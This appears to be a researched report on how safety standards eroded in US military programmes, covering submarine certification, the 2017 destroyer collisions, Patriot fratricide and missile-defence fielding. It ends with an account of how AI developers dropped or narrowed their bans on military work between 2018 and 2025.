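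The one loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. She had no SUBSAFE certification, so the Navy has still never lost a certified submarine. *Submiss* (1999), by the Senate aide Mark Bradley, uses declassified papers to trace why she had none. By 1966 submarines were spending so long in shipyards that the Chief of Naval Operations approved a trial of shorter, cheaper overhauls, starting with Scorpion. His successor told a congressman in 1967 that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes made the Navy put off part of the safety work. As of April 1968, the Navy did not expect to fully certify Scorpion until 1974.

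*Scorpion*'s 1967 overhaul cost $3.2 million, mostly for work on the reactor, while a standard overhaul cost over $20 million and took almost two years. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)* calls this period an "extended overhaul", but the dates it gives include months of trials and training at sea. *Scorpion* sailed for the Mediterranean in February 1968 without a working emergency system for blowing her ballast tanks.

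People still disagree about whether the missing work contributed to the deaths. The Navy's court of inquiry found no connection, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Bradley suspects that flooding, perhaps through the trash disposal unit, overwhelmed a submarine in poor repair. *Why the Scorpion Was Lost* (2018), published by IUSSCAA, an association of veterans of the Navy's undersea listening network, attributes the loss to an explosion.

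The papers are clearer about the Navy's decision to postpone safety work than about the sinking of Scorpion. The Navy made that decision for operational reasons, only three years after Thresher sank. It partly compensated by forbidding submarines that had not received the full work to dive to their design depth. According to Bradley, it quietly abandoned the short overhauls after Scorpion sank.

Standards also slipped on certified submarines. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of the whole programme, and the next year it set up the separate safety and quality office. The office's auditors found discrepancies inside the certification boundary. A group of senior engineers and managers, whose work became more urgent after the Challenger accident, found complacency "fostered by past success" and a tendency to treat standards as goals. The Navy then tightened the programme, although it had not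 lost a certified submarine. The main source for this account is an admiral describing his own programme.

### The collisions of 2017

A team of 34, working to a sixty-day deadline, reconstructed both accidents for the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). On the night of June 17, Fitzgerald was crossing a busy shipping lane off Japan. The officer in charge of the bridge team expected to pass 1,500 yards ahead of an approaching ship, but the bridge team had not calculated how close the two would come. Sailors in the combat information centre, who should have been tracking nearby traffic, had missed several vessels. The container ship ACX Crystal struck Fitzgerald's side, killing seven sailors.

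On August 21, shortly before 5:24 a.m., McCain was entering the Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor to take the throttles. The bridge team moved the steering to the second console by mistake, and the helmsman reported that the steering had failed, although it had not. Control of the steering then passed between stations four times in two minutes. The second sailor slowed only one of the two propeller shafts without realising it, and the ship swung into the path of the merchant ship Alnic MC. Ten sailors died in the collision.

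Three people on McCain's bridge were on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser under repair after running aground in January. Two of them had qualification dates that matched the day they came aboard McCain, and neither had requalified on the ship.

The crews of the Fitzgerald and the McCain were both tired. The Fitzgerald's crew had reported back from shore leave by six in the morning and worked a full day before the night watch began at ten. On the McCain, the second-in-command and the navigator wanted the larger team that handles difficult passages in place at five in the morning. The captain delayed it until six, partly to let the crew sleep, and the collision happened between five and six.

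### Expired certificates and routine waivers

Both destroyers were based in Japan, close to possible crises. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had found in May 2015 that the cruisers and destroyers based there had no dedicated training periods in their schedules. In January 2015, 7 percent of their crews' warfare certifications had expired, rising to 37 percent by June 2017. Over two-thirds of those had been expired for at least five months, CNN (2017) reported from a copy of GAO's testimony. The Navy's own figures show a similar decline, from 93 percent of certifications completed in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016.

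The ships spent an average of 162 days at sea in 2016, up from 116 the year before. Requests for missile-defence patrols, exercises and shows of presence came from several sources, and the U.S. Navy's reviewers wrote that "every task was a priority". Commanders cancelled 84 training events to meet operational demands.

A ship with an expired certification could sail if its captain wrote a risk assessment and mitigation plan. The plan was supposed to describe the danger, show how the ship would recertify and reduce the danger until it did. The Navy intended such plans to be rare, but by 2017 nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one. In almost all of them, the captain gave a lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy, which did not make the ship safer until the training took place. In the 1960s, the depth limit on uncertified submarines had at least kept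 them out of the deepest water.

Even an up-to-date assessment gave limited protection. In February 2017, instructors testing Fitzgerald's navigation wrote by hand in most of the exercises that the bridge was communicating badly with other stations, but their summary did not mention the pattern. Vaughan had described how information was lost in the same way as it moved up the organisation at NASA.

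Senior officers also had reassuring statistics. The number of accidents had been falling slowly, and a 2013 briefing reported no apparent correlation between missed training and accidents. When the Navy's reviewers reexamined the raw data, they found that crude analysis had produced misleading trends.

### What the two reviews concluded

According to the first review, which the Navy published in autumn 2017, pressure to meet growing demand had led commanders, staff and crews to rationalise shortcuts, and each successful voyage seemed to confirm that they were right. The U.S. Pacific Fleet described the result as a habit of rationalising "declining standards". The demand came from the military's own headquarters and from officers who found it hard to refuse a task, with no commercial rival involved.

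Navy Secretary Richard Spencer had ordered a second, more independent study, the Strategic Readiness Review, which appeared in December and covered several decades. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases High-Level Readiness Review* (2017) reported that the fleet had shrunk by half since 1989 while the share deployed at any one time had doubled. The U.S. Navy, summarizing the findings, wrote that departures from standards had been "normalized and subsequently institutionalized".

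The naval analyst Bryan Clark (2017), in *Reviewing the Navy's Strategic Readiness Review*, praised Spencer for stating plainly that the Navy would have to refuse some deployments until the fleet grew, but thought the study lacked hard data. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* objected that the study's abstract language excused senior leaders. The complaint is reasonable, since somebody had the authority to send uncertified ships to sea. The first review placed that authority with the commander of the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific. The Navy had dismissed him by September (WTKR, *US Navy ships in deadly collisions had dismal training records*, 2017). The same review added, however, that decisions to use such ships had been made without a full understanding of their condition.

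### Why the two systems performed differently

Shortages of time and people are the most obvious explanation, but they can explain only why certifications expired, not why the Navy let ships sail without them. The Navy had cut surface crews between 2009 and 2013 and only partly restored them, and gCaptain's *Over a Third of U.S. Navy Ships in Pacific Lack Training Certification* cites GAO's finding that some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week. But the Navy's reviewers concluded that, apart from crew numbers, direct funding for the readiness of the ships in Japan was not a factor. The submarine force had shortages too. Crowded shipyards led to Scorpion's cheap overhaul, and Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that cuts in engineering staff left him worried about proper oversight of submarine construction.

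A surface ship could receive as many as 238 inspections and assistance visits in three years, but visiting teams often fixed the faults they found, and many did not want to get sailors into trouble. Captains received long technical reports with little frank judgement of their crews.

SUBSAFE's narrow scope probably helped. Rear Admiral Tom Eccles (2013), in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*, gave it two aims, keeping the hull watertight and recovering from a flood. Strict rules are easier to enforce when there are few of them, and a sound weld does not forget its training. A bridge team changes with every new posting and loses skill without practice, so documentary proof can do less for it. But better standards on submarines were not confined to the parts inside the boundary. The Navy's reviewers compared inspections of navigation equipment, which SUBSAFE does not cover, over two years:

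| Ships inspected | Average faults at the start (high-risk) | Average faults at the end (high-risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 submarines | 6 (2) | 1 (0) |
| 40 cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers | 35 (6) | 18 (0) |
| 20 amphibious ships and aircraft carriers | 68 (12) | 23 (0) |

All these ships carried the same basic navigation equipment. The Navy's experts attributed the gap to submarine technicians, who both operate and maintain their equipment and tend to hold higher standards.

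The memory of Thresher may be part of the reason. In annual training, people who work on submarines watch a film about her and listen to two minutes of a submarine's hull collapsing. But although a disaster can persuade an organisation to build a safety system, someone still has to enforce it years later. The Navy deferred Scorpion's safety work while the memory of Thresher was still fresh, and that memory did not prevent the complacency of the 1980s. The surface fleet also had warnings, including eight major accidents in the decade before 2017 and a 2009 assessment that attributed a decline in readiness to cost-cutting.

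Separated authority has the most support. The Navy had not separated responsibility for preparing the ships in Japan from responsibility for using them, and no independent organisation checked their certifications. Other fleets had structural checks against slipping standards, and the U.S. Navy's reviewers judged the ships in Japan fragile by comparison. Comparing these ships with surface ships elsewhere is more informative than comparing them with submarines, because the other surface ships had similar equipment, traditions and accident histories. The comparison is still imperfect, because ships based in the United States also had more time set aside for training, and one of them, USS Lake Champlain, had a collision in May 2017 when it turned in front of a fishing boat, which struck its side.

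The reforms followed the same reasoning. The reviewers called for the Navy to cancel every existing risk plan until it had examined all the ships in Japan. They also wanted it to make permanent Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, a separate headquarters that would maintain, train and certify those ships. The separation was partial, because the new group and the Seventh Fleet both still came under the Pacific Fleet. The reviewers also called for regular sleep schedules, reports of near misses and a return to planned deployments, and wanted a single headquarters to take charge of readiness across the whole Navy by September 2018. Crew shortages and fatigue continued after the reorganisation, and in 2021 Congress's auditors concluded that the Navy had more to do on both, and on training.

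## Weapons fielded before testing was finished: Patriot and national missile defence

The certificates that expired on the Navy's destroyers were supposed to show that a crew was ready. The comparable evidence for a new weapon comes from operational testing, in which ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use it in realistic conditions. Engineers do developmental testing earlier, to check whether the design works at all.

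Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, according to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003*. The office exists to give decision makers independent evidence of how a weapon will perform in combat, before they commit to full-rate production or send it to the troops. The director, a Senate-confirmed civilian, answers to the Secretary of Defense and reports to Congress every year. DOT&E calls its founding principle "fly before you buy".

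The office approves the operational test plans for major weapons and judges whether the results show that a weapon is effective and suitable for combat. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that the law requires this testing before a weapon can go beyond low-rate production. The office can insist on a test and publish the result, but it has no veto. The Pentagon may still buy a weapon after a bad report, and it may send early production models to war before the tests are complete. The Pentagon cut the office's staff sharply in 2025.

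Thomas Christie, who directed DOT&E in the early 2000s, thought the pressure was growing. He wrote in its *Annual Report FY 2002* that the emphasis on cost and schedule was producing a practice "in which learning about performance is avoided", because a poor result meant further delay. He listed four programmes that had departed from their approved testing requirements that year.

### Patriot before 2003

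A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and up to eight missile launchers. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

The engineering psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is far more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

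That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to handle each step. The Pentagon at first credited Patriot with almost flawless performance but later revised those claims significantly (*Pentagon Claims PAC-3 Success Against Iraqi Missiles*, Arms Control Today). There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in the system turned into complacency and then into "unwarranted trust" in the automatic mode.

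In a 1992 paper, Hawley summarised research showing that people who supervise automated systems stop checking a machine that is usually right and are slow to take over when it is wrong. He urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious, without success. The Army then used less experienced crews and shortened their training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that operators had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

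Testing had also exposed problems with the PAC-3, a new interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it. Arms Control Today reported that it missed only one of ten targets in developmental tests, but that something went wrong in every operational test between February and May 2002, and it destroyed two of its five targets. Production continued at a low rate, as the law allowed. FlightGlobal reported 92 missiles in the first three batches and plans for 72 more.

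Patriot completed its initial operational test before the invasion of Iraq. It had not shown that it could fire interceptors in quick succession, the standard method against ballistic missiles, but it did so successfully in the war. The limited test equipment was a more serious problem. According to DOT&E's *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the Army had only one flight simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. Both of the fatal accidents in Iraq involved poor communication between a battery and other units, or mistakes they shared.

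### The Tornado and the F/A-18

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22–23, 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry:

1. The pilot began his descent. Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them.
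2. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically in code. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.
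4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had followed their training to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They also had little outside information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

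Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to check again before the system could fire. Eleven days later, on April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified a missile and concluded that it was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary does not explain why the plane looked like a much faster missile.

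In both accounts, people acted on a missile that did not exist. Hawley says the missile on the screen was a false track caused by interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, the standby rule turned a routine order into an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under stress.

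### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements were successful and the ninth probably was, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths. The board also identified three shortfalls behind the accidents:

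- The encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.
- Patriot, airborne radar and Navy ships did not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the thirty days of the war.

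The last of these explains how a small error rate could do so much harm. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so the two mistakes were almost a fifth of its eleven engagements. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former director of the test office, told the Los Angeles Times that if crews could not tell a missile from an airplane, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

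The board wanted more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley doubts that more control is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within a minute. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley's warning proved right, which may have influenced his account of how the Army ignored him, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system too much.

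After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, which in practice removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Sandia's Carl Carlson had predicted in 1959 that a nuclear accident could damage readiness by provoking new limits on the weapons. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's identifications, but by 2017 it had not made their training much longer. Hawley was still seeing similar mistakes in tests of new software.

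### The order to field missile defence by 2004

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which is meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles, went into service without even an operational test like Patriot's. Each of its interceptors is a three-stage rocket that releases a "kill vehicle" in space. The kill vehicle has to distinguish the enemy warhead from decoys and debris, then steer into it.

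In August 2000, after two of the first three intercept attempts had failed, the test office advised that the results justified more development but not deployment. It also made fifty recommendations for better tests. In September, President Bill Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor.

In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reorganised the programme under a new Missile Defense Agency with looser rules. Normally, the military sets requirements for a weapon and testers judge whether it meets them. The new agency would instead build the system in two-year blocks, and the test office would describe what each block had demonstrated. The agency could field a block with known shortcomings and keep working on them. Christie said that his staff still had access to all the information they needed. But decisions now depended on whether the system offered something useful rather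 than whether it met a standard, which made approval much easier.

On December 11, 2002, another intercept test failed when the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Within a week President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the system by 2004. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* described a plan for up to twenty interceptors, sixteen in Alaska and four in California. In February Christie told Congress that the system "has yet to demonstrate significant operational capability", according to Boese's *Missile Defense Systems Not Ready for Action, Pentagon Says*.

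A year later, GAO, Congress's auditor, checked what the Pentagon had done about the fifty recommendations. Its *Missile Defense* (2004) found that the agency was acting on most of those about flight tests but would finish few before the system was due in September. The agency had postponed realistic ground tests of the kill vehicle for lack of money. It had not flight-tested any component in the form it would deploy, and it had no plans to include an important radar in Alaska in a flight test before the deadline. Computer models could not replace these tests because, as DOT&E had warned, nobody could adequately validate models of such an immature system.

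The Missile Defense Agency installed the first interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to launch, once because of a software configuration problem and once because a support arm in the silo did not retract. An interceptor of the operational design first hit a target in September 2006, more than two years after the first one was installed.

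### The second kill vehicle

The agency then did much the same with an improved kill vehicle, called Capability Enhancement II. It had received twelve interceptors with the new kill vehicle by the time it stopped deliveries in 2011. It used two of them in flight tests, in January and December 2010, and both missed. The agency's investigators concluded that the design did not work as intended.

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) attributed such problems to concurrency, which means building a weapon in quantity before testing has confirmed the design. It traced the concurrency to presidential deadlines, set by Bush's 2002 order and President Barack Obama's 2009 schedule for defences in Europe. It did not give competition between companies as the reason. In 2009, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon test interceptors before manufacturing them for use, and the Pentagon had only partly agreed.

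The estimated cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the new kill vehicle worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. A programme official expected repairs to the other ten interceptors to cost around $18 million each, or $180 million in total, according to a GAO passage that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes. The agency also delayed upgrades to older interceptors to pay for the investigation. The new kill vehicle first hit a target in June 2014, about five years after it was supposed to be ready for use.

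### Twelve hits in twenty attempts

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists each intercept attempt up to August 2021. The agency's *Flight Test Ground Based Midcourse Defense-12 (FTG-12)* (2023) records a successful test in December 2023.

| Period | Attempts | Hits | Interceptors and faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | 10 | 5 | Prototypes, two of which failed to launch |
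| 2006–2008 | 3 | 3 | First operational design |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | Two misses by the new kill vehicle, and one kill vehicle that did not separate from its rocket |
| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 | Repaired and upgraded interceptors, including a test that fired two |

The agency's headline figure in 2021 was 12 hits in 19 attempts, but its own table showed 11. One of those hits, from September 2006, is disputed. The interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it, and a later director of the test office called the result "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*.

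With a hit rate of 60 percent, the military can improve its odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If four interceptors each had an independent 60 percent chance of hitting, the chance that all four would miss would be 0.4⁴, or less than 3 percent. But interceptors of the same design can share the same fault, as those with the second kill vehicle did. The bomb's safety devices at Goldsboro had the same weakness, since one fall from an aircraft operated most of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) also pointed out that the agency had not yet tested several interceptors against one target, or tested against a target not lit by the sun. The 2019 test with two interceptors addressed the first gap.

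### The case for fielding early

Supporters of the 2002 order acknowledged that the system was unfinished. Rumsfeld called it "a very preliminary, modest capability", and General Ronald Kadish, who ran the agency, said that some things would work and some would not. The United States had no other defence against a long-range missile. If an interceptor has even a modest chance of stopping a nuclear warhead, storing it until testing is complete gives up that chance. The new sites in Alaska and California would also make later tests more realistic.

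This is a good argument for fielding a few early interceptors, as long as leaders know how little the tests have shown and do not take greater risks because they feel protected. It is a much weaker argument for ordering more of an untested design, since the second kill vehicle added cost without providing a reliable defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the test office's 2012 finding that the country's capability against long-range missiles had not increased while the repairs continued. The argument also applies better to national missile defence than to Patriot, because an interceptor that stays in its silo does not endanger friendly aircraft.

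The Navy was more cautious with another system it fielded early. It sent new targeting pods to Afghanistan before they had proved reliable, but DOT&E reported that commanders decided, based on the test results, not to use them in combat. Improved pods later supported dozens of laser-guided weapons in Iraq, with a success rate of 100 percent.

The best-known success of rapid fielding is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavily armoured truck whose V-shaped hull deflects the blast of a bomb buried in the road. Marine commanders in Iraq asked for more than a thousand such vehicles in February 2005, but the Pentagon began buying them in large numbers only after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them his top purchasing priority in May 2007. Delay was also dangerous, because roadside bombs were killing troops in lighter vehicles every week.

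The MRAP programme was also concurrent, with factories building the vehicles while testing was still under way. Congress's auditors said in 2009 that it had worked better than most because the Pentagon had used proven technology, kept its requirements to a minimum and bought from several competing manufacturers. Combat also supplied evidence within weeks, whereas an interceptor waiting in a silo provides almost no evidence of whether it will hit a warhead. Testing continued after delivery, and DOT&E's *FY2012 Annual Report* still had entries for two families of the vehicles.

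The number of lives the vehicles saved is disputed. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Gates wrote that casualty rates in MRAPs were roughly 75 percent lower than in Humvees, the lighter vehicles they replaced. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan used declassified records to compare Army units as their vehicles changed. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), they found that replacing light vehicles with moderately armoured ones reduced deaths in infantry units at a cost they considered reasonable, but that replacing those with MRAPs, which cost about three times as much, did not appreciably reduce deaths further. Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder of the National Defense University had already defended the purchase against an earlier version of this argument in *Why the MRAP Is Worth the Money* (2012).

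The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. Gates's figure concerns the danger to people inside a vehicle, while Rohlfs and Sullivan counted deaths across whole units, including soldiers on foot. Unit totals can also hide a benefit if commanders send better-protected troops down more dangerous roads. The evidence that armour saved lives is strong, but it is less clear that the most expensive vehicles saved many more lives than armoured Humvees would have.

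## How AI developers withdrew their bans on military work, 2018 to 2025

Unlike the defence contractors that built Patriot and the missile interceptors, several leading AI developers began with rules against some or all military work. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI and Google deleted their main bans, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs but made exceptions for the US government. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

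### Project Maven and Google's principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and some resigned over it the next month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then confirmed it would not renew the contract. Days later, according to AP, Pichai published the company's AI principles.

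In these principles, Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm. Google allowed exceptions to the last ban when the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

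In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Bergen, in *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*, pointed out that this left the company's cloud business free to pursue military contracts. The Next Web complained in *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) that the principles left too much "wiggle room". It is unclear whether they would have ruled out Maven, because analysing footage does not itself injure anyone but could directly help someone choose a target.

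### Two deletions and two exceptions

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) recorded OpenAI's old and new wording, and Al Jazeera's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* did the same for Google. Anthropic and Meta published their own terms.

| Date | Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No using the service to "harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example |
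| June 6, 2024 | Anthropic | A general policy against uses such as weapons design | The general policy, plus a right to "tailor use restrictions" for certain government customers |
| November 2024 | Meta | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US agencies and their contractors |
| February 4, 2025 | Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that broke accepted norms | No list of forbidden applications, and a promise to respect "international law and human rights" |

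OpenAI did not announce its change, which was part of a larger rewrite meant to make the policy "clearer". Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that a principle like "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use. OpenAI later gave a more specific reason for the change. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Army Technology that the old ban had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

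According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI was seeking military business by October 2024 and had hired a former security chief of Palantir, a data analytics company with many military contracts. That month OpenAI (2024) described a formal process in which two internal teams assessed each national security partnership. In December it agreed to work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*, 2024). The stated purpose was protecting people from drones, and OpenAI's policy still forbade using its models to develop weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, had told The Intercept in January that the policy's new wording left room for this kind of work. She thought it disingenuous to help build a warfighting platform while claiming no involvement in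 weapons.

Anthropic's change was narrower. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) added a clause on government contracts but still banned weapons design and "battlefield management applications". Anthropic's May 2024 summary of the coming revisions, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), covered elections, privacy and high-risk uses but did not mention the clause. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic explained that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The exception covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that excluded more dangerous models.

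According to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic itself decided which agencies qualified, based on the model's suitability for the task, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency had. In November 2024 it joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) listed data analysis, document review and preparing for operations in time-sensitive situations among the uses. Anthropic kept its limit on domestic surveillance. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI restricted only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow legal monitoring.

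Unlike the other developers, Meta let anyone download its Llama models, so it had few ways to enforce its terms. On November 1, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's main research academy, who had adapted a Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised.

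Days later Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The timing suggests a response to the Chinese paper, but *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) does not mention it. Clegg names fourteen partner companies, several of which had already begun work. Oracle was building a tool for aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting Llama for planning operations. Meta had probably prepared the change before the news broke, although the news may have affected when and how Meta announced it. Meta's policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, still banned military use by everyone else.

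Google's list of forbidden applications was still on its website on January 30, 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*), but was gone by February 4. One of the four original bans had been based on international law and human rights, which the company now used as a general standard. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (AFP, 2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. His attendance is weak evidence of a political motive, since Google had other reasons to want government work.

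### The July 2025 contracts

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence, for a variety of mission areas. CDAO (2025) presented the awards as proof that the Pentagon could buy "at the speed of emerging technology and operational necessity".

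The announcement did not name the missions or describe any tests the models would have to pass. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the department had previously mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. According to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*, OpenAI's work for the department included streamlining purchasing and improving access to healthcare.

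### What the developers gave as reasons

OpenAI's claim that its old rule was too broad is convincing, because protecting open-source software is not warfare, but the company could have allowed that work and kept the rest of the ban. Anthropic showed this was possible five months later by writing a limited exception. Meta could have made a stronger version of OpenAI's argument, because its ban mainly restrained people who respected licences, such as American contractors, and had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

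Competition with China was prominent in Meta's explanation. Clegg wrote that China was racing to develop open models, and he wanted American ones to become the world standard. The Chinese project that Pomfret and Pang described is weak evidence of an urgent threat. Its developers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta research executive called "a drop in the ocean", and Reuters could not confirm what the model could do. Competition with China is a reason for the US government to want good AI, but it does not help anyone judge whether a model is reliable enough for a given military task.

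OpenAI and Google also appealed to a duty to support democratic governments, in very similar words. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that democracies should lead AI development, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google's *Responsible AI*, published when the company dropped its weapons pledge, gave the values as "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". This reason supports rules that distinguish between governments, as Anthropic's criteria and Meta's exception did. Google instead removed the pledge for all customers, though it could still refuse individual ones.

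The developers said much less about revenue. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, thought OpenAI's narrower rule could open the lucrative defence market. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* attributed the wider search for defence customers to strategic and fiscal reasons. Fortune (2024) read Clegg's post mainly as a defence of Meta's open-source strategy, which was also a commercial interest. The immediate sums were modest, since a $200 million contract ceiling is about 1.5 percent of the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by January 2024. The prospect of later contracts was therefore probably a stronger motive than the first ones.

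Military demand does not seem to have forced the earliest change, OpenAI's removal of its ban in January 2024. The Pentagon was interested in AI at the time but still cautious. Two months earlier, Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had said most of the AI on offer was not "technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", as The Intercept recalled. By July 2025 the Pentagon was advertising how fast it could buy AI.

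### Whether the changes weakened safety

The argument that the companies gave up no safety practice when they changed whom they would serve depends on the difference between limits on use and testing standards. In its 2018 principles, Google made its weapons pledge separately from its promise to test AI in constrained environments, where appropriate, and to monitor it after release. Anthropic's exceptions left its Responsible Scaling Policy in force and added a check on whether the model suited the task.

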